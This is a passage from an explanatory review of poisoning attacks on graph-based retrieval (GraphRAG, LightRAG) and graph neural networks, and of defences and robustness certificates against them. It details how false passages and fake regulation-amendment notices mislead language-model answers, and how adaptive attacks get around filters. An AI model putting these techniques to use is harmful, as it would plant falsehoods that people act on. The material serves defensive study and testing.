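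The attack also seemed to change much of the graph, as only 28% of the links in Microsoft's graph of the war article remained. However, a language model may extract somewhat different relations from the same document each time, and Wen and colleagues didn't compare the result with a second graph built from the unaltered text. Some of the change may therefore not have been caused by the attack.

The targeted attack rewrites passages about well-connected entities related to a chosen question. It succeeded 93% of the time on *The Little Prince*, 90% on the Wikipedia article about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and 91% on the article about Japan's asset price bubble. PoisonedRAG succeeded 69% to 72% of the time.

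The paper's headline figure of 48 words is the smallest edit to *The Little Prince*. The average edit was 155 words for the book and about 330 for each article. Wen and colleagues give the book's length as 94,496 words, but English translations have about 17,000, so they may have counted characters. If so, the average edit changed nearly 1% of the book rather than 0.16%.

The attacker also needs to know which entities in the graph are well connected, although Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see it. An attacker could estimate this by building a similar graph from a public article, but not from a company's private files. An edit to Wikipedia would also have to survive until the operator copied the page. A language model asked to find altered passages caught only 12% of those in the targeted attack and 10% in the untargeted one.

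### Comparing attacks on the text and the graph

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), compares plain passage injection with an attack on shared relations under the same conditions. It tests both on a LightRAG system built from official guidance on UK building regulations. The language model extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from 850 chunks. Most of the 150 test questions ask for specific values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and each has a false value for the attacker to promote.

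Both attacks used five false passages per question. In the plain attack, based on PoisonedRAG, each passage repeated the question and stated the false value. In the graph attack, based on GRAGPoison, the passages added a conflicting relation to an entity that also appears elsewhere in the regulations. An attack succeeded only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the false value and none of the correct ones. Refusals counted as failed attacks.

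Before running the attacks, the author registered a prediction that the graph attack would do better, but it did worse. The plain attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%), and the graph attack on 22 (15%). On 20 questions only the plain attack succeeded, and on nine only the graph attack did. If the attacks were equally effective, the plain attack would win by at least this much about 3% of the time, which didn't meet the strict threshold that the thesis used to allow for multiple tests. The results are good evidence against the graph being the easier target, but weaker evidence that the plain attack works better.

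The test may also understate what graph attacks can do. According to the thesis, Liang and colleagues found that the most influential part of GRAGPoison's cover story was the claim that the false relation is more recent. The thesis left this claim out to make the comparison fairer. It also gave each question its own five passages, so it didn't test whether an attacker could use one false relation against many questions instead of writing separate passages for each.

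Success rates were much lower than in the earlier studies partly because the scoring was stricter. The plain attack removed the correct value from about 60% of the answers, but only about a quarter gave the false value instead. Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success in untargeted attacks, which would put the plain attack's success rate at about 60%.

The attack succeeded more often when more false passages were added. With one passage per question, LightRAG cited it every time, but the attack succeeded only 11% to 16% of the time. With five, false text rose from 22% to about 42% of the cited sources, and the success rate rose to 22% to 27%. The author attacked 75 questions at a time, so the five-passage test added 375 false passages to an index of 850 genuine chunks. An attacker would find it much harder to reach that share in a large collection.

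The plain attack also worked with the graph turned off, lowering accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71%. The thesis reports only one run of this test per question and scores it differently, so the result doesn't show whether the graph made the attack weaker or stronger.

The most worrying result came from a smaller test that used the same idea as KEPo. The author added fake notices saying that three regulations had been amended in 2026, then asked about each regulation six times. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said that it had replaced the original. One typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, then said that an amendment had changed it to 900 mm. Because these answers also mentioned the correct value, the scoring never counted the attack as successful and marked many of the answers correct, even though a builder who followed them would use the wrong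 value.

Readers couldn't have spotted the wrong answers by their tone. In the graph attack, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4. In the plain attack, the language model also had to rate its confidence. Only 62% of the answers with the highest rating were correct, compared with 91% without an attack.

### What the combined defence achieved and cost

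The thesis tested three defences against the graph attack:

- A source filter pushes down chunks from files that aren't on an approved list, so that they don't reach the language model.
- A graph check removes relations that contradict a table of official values.
- A citation check compares each sentence of the answer with its cited source and withholds the answer unless the source supports it.

The table shows the results for 72 attacked questions and 78 ordinary ones. Refusals count as wrong answers.

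| Defence | Attack succeeded | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Source filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Citation check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Source filter and graph check | 2% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Source filter and citation check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
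| Graph check and citation check | 5% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | about 26% |

The combined defence stopped every attack, but it made the system almost useless. It refused 80% of the attacked questions and answered fewer of them correctly than the undefended system did. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to about 26% (the 26% is inferred from the thesis's overall totals).

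The citation check caused nearly all the refusals. In the main test, it never found a source that contradicted an answer; it only failed to confirm some answers. LightRAG cites whole files rather than passages, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks. The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered only about half the questions, and the attack made false claims about where a rule applies, not about the number in the rule.

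The source filter alone provided nearly all the benefit. It excludes chunks from unapproved files without judging whether their statements are true. On an index without false documents, it did not measurably reduce accuracy, although another version of the filter lowered accuracy by 32 points.

But the filter can't remove false statements from the graph's descriptions, because LightRAG merges descriptions from different documents without recording where each statement came from. In all five answers where the attack succeeded despite the filter, the system cited no false passage. For two similar cases in a later run, the author examined everything the language model received and found the false claim in the graph's descriptions each time.

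A genuine document got past the filter in the same way. The author wrote 20 questions that depended on a real 2026 amendment. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when it was on the approved list, and 17 when it was in the index but not on the list. The filter should have blocked the unlisted amendment, but the graph's descriptions still contained its content. To prevent this, an operator has to check documents before the language model extracts a graph from them.

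The thesis also tested three attacks designed to evade the individual defences. None did better than the original attack, but this is weak evidence that the combined defence is secure. Each attack had one attempt, without feedback, and the filter excluded its passages regardless of content. None was designed to get a false document onto the approved list or to exploit the graph's descriptions.

### Whether a stronger language model would help

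None of these studies tested the strongest language models of 2026. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in their comparison of ordinary and graph-based RAG, and Wen and colleagues used it to build their graphs. The thesis used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to answer questions, which is a 2026 model but not one of the strongest.

Chen and colleagues tested four models for writing LightRAG's answers: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In local search on the medical questions, KEPo's success rate was between 57% and 60% for all four, so Claude Sonnet 4 was about as easy to mislead as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

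A stronger model might detect more contradictions, but it can't determine from the text alone whether a notice of a new regulation is genuine. It would need to check the official source.

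## Choosing a defence and attacking it again

In the building-regulation test, the source filter stopped nearly every attack, but no attack tried to get a false document onto the approved list. Designers of many published defences likewise tested them only against attackers who knew nothing about them. Operators can intervene at several points between the submission of a fact and the end of model training. Each choice has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking, and an informed attacker can try to work around it.

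### Limiting edits and recording sources

The earliest defence is to control who can edit the graph. An operator can require identity checks, limit each account to a few edits a day or hold some edits until a second person approves them. Edit limits are most useful against attacks on overall accuracy. Corrupting 2% of a graph the size of Wikidata in 2014 takes about a million edits, so at ten edits a day per account, an attacker would need 1,000 accounts for 100 days. Limits do little to stop someone who only wants to change the prediction about Sam and Joe, which may take a single edit.

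For targeted attacks, the choice of which edits need approval matters more. Deletions are the obvious candidates because one chosen deletion usually did far more damage than one chosen addition in the link-prediction tests on WN18RR, and honest users probably delete facts less often than they add them.

Operators can also record each fact's provenance, meaning who added it, when, and from what source. If they later catch a dishonest account, they can remove everything it added and restore what it deleted. They can use the same records to check whether a prediction depends on one contributor. For example, an investigator could retrain the model without the facts that Sam and his associates supplied, and compare Joe's rank before and after. If the rank changes a lot, the prediction depends partly on facts supplied by the people under investigation.

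Requiring approval for new facts makes the graph less complete, because additions are delayed and some honest contributors give up. An informed attacker can still open many accounts and behave well until they are trusted, or plant the falsehood in a source that the operator already trusts. Provenance identifies where a fact came from but doesn't establish that it is true.

### Filtering unlikely links

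A filter removes suspicious links before the model uses them. Jaccard-GCN, an early example, compares the features of the two nodes that each link joins:

Jaccard similarity = (features that both nodes have) / (features that either node has)

Researchers usually test these filters on citation graphs, where the nodes are papers, the features are words and the model predicts each paper's subject. A paper with the words {fraud, graph, bank} and one with {fraud, graph, vector} share two of their four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. A paper with {enzyme, protein} shares no words with either, so the filter deletes any link from it to them. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the network, using the vectors from each round of message passing, and gives poorly matched neighbours little or no weight.

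These filters rely on genuine links joining similar nodes. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, found that attacks tend to reverse a graph's usual pattern. Where links usually join similar nodes, a similarity filter can catch the false links because they join dissimilar ones. But in a graph whose links usually join dissimilar nodes, attacks add links between similar ones, so the filter keeps the false links and deletes genuine ones.

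In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, the defence GNNGuard deleted every link in Chameleon, a graph whose links often join nodes with different labels. No attack then made it misclassify a single target, because the test only used targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack, and changing links can't affect a model that deletes them all. An operator could get the same result by not using the graph, so a robustness score means little without the model's accuracy on an unaltered graph.

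An attacker who knows how the filter works adds only links that pass it. To mislead the model about the fraud paper, they could link it to an enzyme paper that happens to mention a bank. Having to pass the filter limits the attacker's options, but large graphs contain many such pairs. Some filters fail even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, as CARE-GNN's did against gangs that planned their attacks using a plain GCN.

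GJDNet, the defence that Cui and colleagues propose, compares neighbours on several learned aspects of their features separately, so that a false neighbour affects only some of them. It also gives each class a centre and a radius, and can treat a node as ambiguous if its vector falls outside the radius of every class. Suppose the centre for fraudulent accounts is (0, 0), the centre for legitimate ones is (4, 0), and both radii are 1. If an attack moves Sam's vector from (0.5, 0) to (2.5, 0), it is now closer to the legitimate centre but still 1.5 away, outside both circles. An ordinary classifier would clear him, while an operator using GJDNet could send his case to a person. The attacker would have to push Sam's vector further, or create so many ambiguous cases that nobody has time to check them.

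### Learning a cleaned graph

A defence can look for links that don't fit the graph's overall structure, instead of judging each link separately. SVD-GCN does this before training. It treats the graph as a table with a 1 for each link and a 0 for each missing one, then rebuilds the table from its few strongest patterns.

For example, suppose a graph has two groups of three accounts, with every account linked to every other in its group. The table also counts each account as linked to itself. An attacker then adds one link between the groups. If SVD-GCN keeps the two strongest patterns, the false link's weight falls from 1 to 0.56 because it doesn't belong to either pattern, while the genuine links keep a weight of at least 0.96.

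An attacker who knows this can arrange the false links in a pattern. If they connect one account to all three members of the other group, each false link keeps a weight of 0.89. The attack takes three links instead of one, but the compression removes hardly any of their effect.

Pro-GNN cleans the graph while it trains the model. It treats the weight of every possible link as a number to learn, and looks for the weights and the model that together minimise

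prediction error + changes to the graph + number of links + complexity of the pattern + differences between linked nodes

The developer sets a weight for each term. Minimising the prediction error leads the model to keep links that help it classify the labelled nodes, while the other terms penalise links that look out of place.

In tests by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, this reduced accuracy on unaltered graphs only slightly, if at all. Across four such graphs, Pro-GNN's accuracy ranged from 2.5 percentage points below a plain GCN's to 1.3 points above it. When Metattack, a standard poisoning attack, changed a number of links equal to 25% of the graph's total, Pro-GNN scored 70% on the citation graph Cora, compared with 48% for the GCN. On Polblogs, a graph of political blogs, Pro-GNN scored 63%, compared with 49% for the GCN.

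The amount of computation is a more serious drawback. A graph with 100,000 nodes has about 5 billion possible links, each with a weight to learn. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step will also look for false links that reduce the prediction error on the labelled nodes, because the model is more likely to keep those.

### Robust averaging

Robust averaging changes how the model combines neighbours, without changing the graph. In the earlier example of dilution, Sam had five neighbours with scores of 0.7, and three new accounts with scores of 0 were enough to hide him from a detector that used the mean. The median stays at 0.7 after three or four additions. With five, half of the scores are 0 and half are 0.7, so the median falls to 0.35, below the detector's threshold, and Sam escapes detection.

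With the median, the attack needs five accounts instead of three. If Sam had 50 suspicious neighbours, it would need 50 instead of 21. The median gives almost no protection to someone with a single neighbour, since one new account lowers it from 0.7 to 0.35.

A plain median is awkward to train because small changes in most of its inputs don't affect it. Soft-Median-GDC therefore takes a weighted average in which neighbours count for less the further they are from the median. If the weight is e^(−distance / 0.2), each of the three innocent accounts has a weight of 0.03, and the average is 0.69. The defence also links nodes several steps apart, so each node has more neighbours to average over.

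A model that uses the median of neighbours' scores ignores a minority of neighbours even when they are informative. Suppose an account has two neighbours with scores of 0.9 and three with scores of 0.1. The mean is 0.42, which might justify a closer look, but the median is 0.1. Such cases are common in fraud detection. Most neighbours of a fake review in YelpChi are legitimate, so a detector that follows the majority would miss many fakes even without an attack.

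### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. The goal is to find the model settings θ that minimise

max over permitted graphs G′ of [ average error of model θ on G′ ]

where the permitted graphs are those that an attacker could produce within the budget. Ordinary training minimises the error on the original graph only. If one model has an error of 0.1 on the original graph and 2.0 on the worst permitted graph, while another has 0.3 and 0.6, ordinary training prefers the first and adversarial training the second. The difference between 0.1 and 0.3 is what the operator pays on days when nobody attacks.

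Finding the worst permitted graph is usually impossible, so developers train against whatever attack is fast enough to run at every training step. FLAG and GraphAT, two well-known methods, alter the nodes' features or vectors instead of the links because this takes less computation. An attacker who knows how the model was trained then uses edits that the training didn't cover, such as changing links instead of features, or making more changes. Training on misleading evidence had this weakness against ROAR because it didn't cover ROAR's false facts.

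### What an adaptive attack involves

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In the median example, suppose a researcher tests the defence with three new accounts because three were enough against the mean. Sam's score won't move at all, and the researcher may report perfect robustness. But an attacker who knows about the median will add five accounts, which is enough to move the score.

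With real models, the main difficulty in attacking a defence again is often mathematical. Most attacks on GNNs use gradients, which show how a small change to each link would affect the prediction. If the defence is a filter that either keeps or deletes each link, a small change usually doesn't alter its decision, so the gradient is zero. The defence then seems strong only because the attack lacks the information it needs to choose which links to change.

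The usual remedy is to replace the abrupt decision with a smooth curve while planning the attack. For example, a defence might calculate

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ / 0.5))

for each link, where θ is a learned measure of how trustworthy the link is, and keep the link if s is above 0.5. With θ at 0.2, s is 0.60 and the link stays. With θ at −0.2, s is 0.40 and the link goes. The attacker uses the real decision to see what the model would predict but follows the slope of s to choose the next edit. This shows them which false links are close to passing.

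*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) sets out a six-step procedure for this kind of work. The tester first works out how the defence operates, then tries low-effort attacks, including edits that worked on similar models. Next, the tester launches a gradient-based attack on the defended model, repairs any broken gradients, adjusts the quantity the attack maximises, and tunes the attack's settings.

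They applied the procedure to seven popular defences, but not to adversarial training. Five were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN and Soft-Median-GDC. The other two were RGCN, which gives less weight to neighbours whose vectors it estimates to be uncertain, and GRAND, which trains the model to give consistent answers while randomly hiding some nodes' features.

Tests with non-adaptive attacks had overstated the defences' robustness by about 40% on average. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most improved on it only marginally or not at all. An operator who had installed one of the weaker defences would have had a slower, more complex system that was easier to attack.

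These results come from citation graphs and assume an attacker who knows the defence in detail, so they don't show what a typical fraudster could do. But inventors often publish a defence's design, and an attacker can train a copy. The results are a good reason to distrust any claim of robustness based only on non-adaptive attacks.

### What newer tests add

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* addresses another weakness of earlier research: each group used its own settings. It reports more than 453,000 experiments, in which every model was tuned on unaltered data and tested against the same attacks on several random splits of each graph. Each test targeted 50 nodes, including some with many neighbours and some with few.

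GNNGuard did best on the three graphs whose links mostly join similar nodes, and GRAND came second. When the attacker could change one link before the model made its prediction, the strongest of seven attacks fooled a GCN on 32% to 36% of the targets, depending on the graph, and GNNGuard on 5% to 8%. On the two graphs whose links often join dissimilar nodes, RUNG did best. Most attacks of this kind fooled it on at most about 2% of the targets. When RUNG was trained on the altered graph, the strongest attacks against it succeeded 16% to 21% of the time.

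Mujkanovic and colleagues had included both GNNGuard and GRAND in the seven defences they retested. The two sets of results are compatible because the benchmark mostly covers attacks planned on a substitute model without knowing which defence is in use, and excludes attacks designed to get around a particular defence. Aiming one general attack, PR-BCD, directly at the defended models made only a marginal difference. That is mildly reassuring, but an attack can fail against a defended model simply because nobody has repaired the model's gradients.

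The choice of targets also changed the results considerably. Attacks on undefended models succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most neighbours, while nodes with few neighbours were much easier targets. Many earlier studies chose targets without considering how many neighbours they had, which probably made attacks look stronger and defences more necessary than they are in dense graphs. An operator could reasonably focus most of its defensive effort on new or sparsely connected accounts.

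One very simple attack uses no gradients and picks nodes by their features and number of links. Against defended models, it did more damage than any of the sophisticated attacks in 19 of 45 tests without retraining and in 18 of 45 with retraining. One possible reason is that attacks planned on an undefended stand-in model make the sort of edits that defences are built to catch. A developer who tests a defence only against well-known attacks could miss a simple one that does more damage.

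There is almost no evidence on large graphs. On a citation graph with about 169,000 nodes, which is small for a bank, only three attacks and two undefended models finished within the benchmark's 120-hour limit. Changing one link was enough for the best attack to fool the GCN on 37% of the targets. The benchmark has no complete results for any defence at that size.

Some recent papers test their defences against adaptive attacks. *GPromptShield*, by Song, Li and colleagues (2026), protects GNNs that developers train in advance and then adapt to a new task by adding small learned vectors to the nodes' features. It gives extra vectors to nodes that look vulnerable because they have few neighbours, differ from their neighbours, or have links that a detector considers suspicious. Song and colleagues report that this makes the models more resilient to both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks. However,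 they say the adaptive attacks were designed for the most representative defence in each of seven categories. If they reused those attacks without adapting them to GPromptShield, the result is weaker evidence than the word "adaptive" suggests.

### RGDM's adaptive test

RGDM, the defence by Wang and colleagues, adds to the attacked graph without removing anything. It trains a generator on that graph, with a filter that makes the generator less likely to copy suspicious links. The generator then produces artificial nodes with labels and links, and the operator trains an ordinary or robust GNN on the combined graph. The attacker's links remain but make up a smaller share of the total. On Citeseer, a citation graph, adding 785 artificial links reduced the ratio of altered links to other links from 25% to about 20.6%.

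Wang and colleagues attacked the combined graph with full knowledge of the generator, the filter and the GNN. In the more demanding version, the attacker also used a smooth curve like the one above to follow gradients through the filter. The table shows the accuracy of SG-GSR, a robust GNN, and how many percentage points RGDM added.

| Graph | SG-GSR, no attack | Gain from RGDM | SG-GSR, standard attack | Gain from RGDM | SG-GSR, adaptive attack | Gain from RGDM |
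|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.5 | 0.4 | 77.8 | 1.3 | 74.5 | 2.4 |
| Citeseer | 75.8 | 0.8 | 72.7 | 2.6 | 69.2 | 3.2 |
| Polblogs | 95.9 | 0.2 | 87.8 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 2.2 |
| Pubmed | 87.7 | 2.6 | 87.2 | 1.4 | 84.6 | 1.7 |

RGDM kept its advantage under the adaptive attack and did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack, a better record than most of the seven older defences. But the gains are small, and extra training data may explain part of them. On Pubmed, RGDM helped more without an attack than with one.

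It is also odd that RGDM's advantage grew when the attacker knew how it worked. One possible reason is that the attacker could change only as many links as before, although the combined graph was larger. Another is that the attack was weak. It lowered the accuracy of SG-GSR with RGDM by only 2 to 3 points more than the standard attack did, though a strong defence could also explain such a small difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't establish immunity to other adaptive attacks.

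RGDM also takes a long time to train. Training the first part of its generator on one high-end graphics card took about two and a half hours for Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, and seven and a half hours for the graph with 169,000 nodes. An operator who updates the graph daily would have to decide how often to retrain it.

### How much carries over to knowledge graphs

Most of these defences assume that every link means the same thing and that each node has features to compare. Similarity between two nodes is a reasonable clue to whether a link is genuine in a citation graph, but links in a knowledge graph can join things with almost nothing in common, such as the person and the account in (Sam, holds, account 1). A filter would need to learn what normal links look like for each relation separately, and would have few examples of the rare ones.

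TransE and DistMult don't use node features, so the natural filter is the model's own score for each triple. But training raises the scores of all triples in the graph, so false triples added by an attacker may score highly too. A developer can reduce this problem by scoring each triple with a model that wasn't trained on it. An attacker who knows about this defence would respond by adding several false triples that support one another.

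Score-based filters are also risky on sparse graphs, where Memariani and colleagues often did the most harm by corrupting low-scoring triples. A filter that deletes those triples could cause much of the same damage.

Robust averaging can also be used in GNNs for typed links, but it protects them less. In a sparse graph, a node may have only one neighbour of a given type, so the median for that type is that neighbour's value, and a single false neighbour can shift it. KGE models such as TransE don't average neighbours when they make a prediction, so there is no average to replace with a median.

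The defences are weakest against deletions. Filters and medians deal with links that shouldn't be there, but the most effective attacks on link prediction remove facts. A learned graph could in principle restore a missing link, but the model would have to predict the same fact that the attacker has made hard to predict. A complete edit history solves the problem more directly, because it lets the operator see what was removed and restore it. For a knowledge graph, control over edits is therefore probably more useful than any defence inside the model.

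Few researchers have built defences for KGE models, and in their survey Sharma and colleagues found only one meant to stop deliberate attacks. TrustRec's published tests covered only random errors. Xi and colleagues came closer to an adaptive test when they tried a filter against ROAR, because that attack already favoured false facts that fitted the model well. However, the filter deleted far more true facts than false ones. None of this evidence justifies relying on a defended KGE model against a capable attacker.

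### A test procedure

An operator can test a defence without waiting for better research. The test should run on a private copy of the system:

1. List what an outsider can change, such as opening an account, adding a fact or deleting one, and what each change costs them. Set the budget in those terms as well as in numbers of edits.
2. Choose the predictions that matter, and include some about entities with few links. Train several models on a trusted copy of the graph to see how much these predictions vary without an attack.
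3. Measure accuracy on the unaltered graph with the defence, without it, and with no graph. If the defended model does no better than the one with no graph, the defence has thrown away the useful information.
4. Make random edits within the budget, then try simple attacks and edits that worked on an undefended model. If the model changes its training data or retrains regularly, retrain it after each attack.
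5. Give someone who didn't build the defence its full design and enough time to attack it. They should look for edits that pass every filter and replace any abrupt decision with a smooth one when they use gradients.
6. Check the attack by raising the budget. If the model uses the graph, a very large number of edits should break it. If they don't, the attack is probably faulty.
7. Attack an undefended model with equal effort, and compare the budgets at which the two models fail. Repeat the test whenever the defence, the model or the rules for editing change.

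## Proving that a prediction cannot be changed

A robustness certificate proves that no attack can change a specific prediction, provided the attacker makes only a specified kind of edit and stays within a specified budget. Even thorough testing can't prove this, because a better attack may exist that the tests didn't try.

A certificate for one account's label doesn't cover another account's. If it allows for up to 10 added or deleted links, it doesn't cover an eleventh, or a false entry in the account's own records. It also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. A detector that labels every account legitimate would be certified against any number of edits, because no edit can change its output. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are both correct and certified, for each number of edits allowed.

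### Certifying a prediction by vote

One way to get such a proof is to have many models vote. Suppose a developer divides a graph's links into 60 parts and trains a separate GNN on each. Of these, 45 label Sam fraudulent and 15 label him legitimate. If each altered link can change at most one vote, it can narrow the gap by at most two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. After 14 alterations the result is still at least 31 to 29. A fifteenth could produce a tie, so the outcome would depend on the rule for breaking ties. In general,

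certified budget = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the winner would lose a tie and 0 otherwise. Even a unanimous vote among 60 models can't certify more than 30 changes.

The proof depends on how the developer divides the links. Voting methods use a hash function, which turns the names of a link's two nodes into a number that looks random but is always the same for those names. That number determines the part, so the link between Sam and Joe goes to the same place whatever else is in the graph. If the developer instead sorted the links alphabetically and cut the list into 60 equal parts, one new link near the top could shift every later boundary and change all 60 parts. The proof also requires training to be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

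The operator doesn't need a clean graph to use this guarantee. Suppose an attacker has already added six false links, and the operator calculates a certified budget of 10 changes on the altered graph. The guarantee covers every graph within 10 changes of that one, including the original, so the model would have made the same prediction without the attack.

*AGNNCert* (2025) defends against evasion attacks by running one trained GNN on each part of the graph and taking a vote over the predictions. A voting defence against poisoning attacks has to train a separate model on each part.

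### What PGNNCert guarantees

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, do this with a method called PGNNCert. It covers changes to links, nodes and features, and comes in two versions. The link-based version hashes each link separately. The number of votes an attacker can change is then at most

links added + links deleted + links of added nodes + links of deleted nodes + links of nodes with altered features

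A new node counts toward the attacker's budget only through its links, because a node without links can't send messages to others. This makes the guarantee weak against attackers who add new accounts or reviews. In the simulated attacks on fraud detectors, each fake review had about 83 links, more than three times the largest budget that 50 voters can certify.

The node-based version treats every link as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same part. In the other parts, a new node can receive messages but can't send any, so it doesn't affect the models there. When the task is to label nodes, the limit becomes

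2 × (links added + links deleted) + nodes added + nodes deleted + nodes with altered features

A new review now counts as one change, no matter how many links it has. A changed link between existing nodes counts twice, because its two directions may fall in different parts. Li and colleagues used 50 parts for labelling nodes, which allows at most 25 changed votes. By their formula, this covers 25 new nodes or 12 changed links, although they describe it as 25 links and nodes in total.

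A more serious problem is that the guarantee for altered features holds only when the task is to label whole graphs, such as molecules, as Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. When the task is to label nodes, every part contains all the nodes and their features, so changing the features of one labelled account could affect the training of all 50 models.

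Voting usually lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attack, since each model receives only a fraction of the links. With a GCN as the basic model, accuracy on the citation graph Cora-ML fell from 73% to 68%. On Pubmed it fell from 86% to 83% or 85%, depending on the version, and on Citeseer it rose by one percentage point. The largest loss was on a set of molecules, where the link-based version scored 88%, compared with 99% for an ordinary GCN. Training also takes up to 50 or 60 times as much computation, although the models can be trained in parallel.

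The table shows certified accuracy on two sets of protein graphs, where the model labels each whole graph. Li and colleagues used 60 parts here. Bagging is an earlier voting method.

| Proteins and method | No links changed | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, Bagging | 76% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS, PGNNCert by link | 74% | 52% | 26% | 0% |
| PROTEINS, PGNNCert by node | 78% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
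| DD, Bagging | 79% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| DD, PGNNCert by link | 79% | 58% | 33% | 6% |
| DD, PGNNCert by node | 77% | 34% | 1% | 0% |

PGNNCert clearly improves on Bagging, but its guarantees cover only very small numbers of changes. The training graphs in PROTEINS contain about 40,000 links, and if an attacker can change 10 of them, PGNNCert certifies a correct label for only 26% of the test graphs. An actual attack with 10 changes might do much less damage, because the proof assumes that every altered link changes a vote in the attacker's favour, which is unlikely in practice.

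### When ignoring the links works better

PGNNCert's results on Cora-ML look much stronger. With 60 parts, the node-based version had a certified accuracy of 59% at a budget of 25. When Li and colleagues attacked it with Metattack, which wasn't designed for voting models, 40 changes lowered accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%.

Gosch and colleagues compared PGNNCert with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that uses only each node's own features. Changing links can't affect an MLP's predictions, so its certified accuracy stays the same no matter how many links are changed. The MLP had higher certified accuracy than PGNNCert's node-based version on every graph in the comparison. PGNNCert's proof for changed links is valid, but an operator could get a stronger guarantee by ignoring the links.

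Dividing the graph destroys most of its structure. Cora-ML has about 8,400 links and 3,000 nodes, so each of 60 parts contains about 140 links, and at least 90% of the nodes in a typical part have no links. The models probably agree so often because they rely mainly on the features, which are the same in every part.

Gosch and colleagues designed a voting method, ST-GPA, that compensates for the links missing from each part. Within each part, a GNN trained on the few remaining links predicts every node's class. ST-GPA then links the nodes that the GNN most confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the enlarged graph. The added links depend only on that part's data, so a false link can still change only one vote.

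This allows 800 parts, which raises the limit to 400 changed links, about 5% of those in Cora-ML. Accuracy without an attack returned to roughly 70% to 80%, and certified accuracy was higher than the MLP's over a range of attack budgets. However, there is little room to improve on the MLP, which scored 74% on Cora-ML, compared with 79% for an ordinary GCN trained on the whole graph.

ST-GPA can also certify predictions against false labels. Dividing Cora-ML's 843 training labels among 80 parts leaves each part with only about 10 labels for seven classes, and accuracy falls to about 40%. ST-GPA first spreads the labels in each part to neighbouring nodes, then trains a GNN and adds its most confident predictions as further labels, which restores most of the lost accuracy. Certifying against false links and false labels together is much harder. The smaller graphs allowed only about 10 parts,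 and the resulting certificates offered hardly any protection against even one change.

The certificate for links assumes that the nodes, features and labels are genuine, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who opens new accounts. ST-GPA also needs most links to join nodes of the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, it started to help when about 60% of links did, and it worked well when more than 70% did. So it may be a poor fit for fraud detection, where most of a fake review's neighbours can be legitimate.

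Graph size is another limit. The label certificate worked on a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, but the link certificate didn't scale to it. Training one part took 68 seconds when ST-GPA added only as many links as the graph already had, so training 800 parts one after another would take about 15 hours. ST-GPA usually needs to add many more links.

### Calculating how training would respond

Unlike voting proofs, which treat training as a black box, a second approach calculates how every permitted change would affect training. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used it for altered node features. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues extended it to false labels in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024).

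Retraining the model on every possible set of false labels is hopeless except in very small cases. With 100 labelled nodes and 10 false labels, there are about 17 trillion combinations. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead use a mathematical result about very wide neural networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, a network trained with a suitable loss function makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier. With two classes, its score for node t is

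score = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ

Here yᵢ is the label of training node i, either +1 or −1. Qₜᵢ measures how closely the network relates nodes t and i, and αᵢ is the weight that training gives to node i. A positive score puts node t in class +1.

For example, suppose three labelled accounts have Q values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with Sam's account, their labels are +1, +1 and −1, and all the weights are 1. Sam's score is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.7. Reversing the second label lowers it to 0.1, which doesn't change his class, but reversing the first lowers it to −0.3, which changes it. This prediction therefore has no certificate against one false label.

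In practice, changing the labels also changes the weights. The best weights satisfy a known set of equations, so Sabanayagam and colleagues add these as constraints and use a solver to find the labels and weights that move the score furthest towards the other class. If the predicted class still doesn't change, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the solver has found a successful attack. The certificate is therefore exact, whereas a voting certificate can miss predictions that are safe.

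Sabanayagam and colleagues ran one test on the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes. With one false label allowed, certified accuracy was 79% for the best GNN, 53% for the worst and 23% for an MLP. The MLP ignores links, so false links cannot affect it, but it had the least protection against false labels in this test. With four false labels allowed, no GNN prediction was certified.

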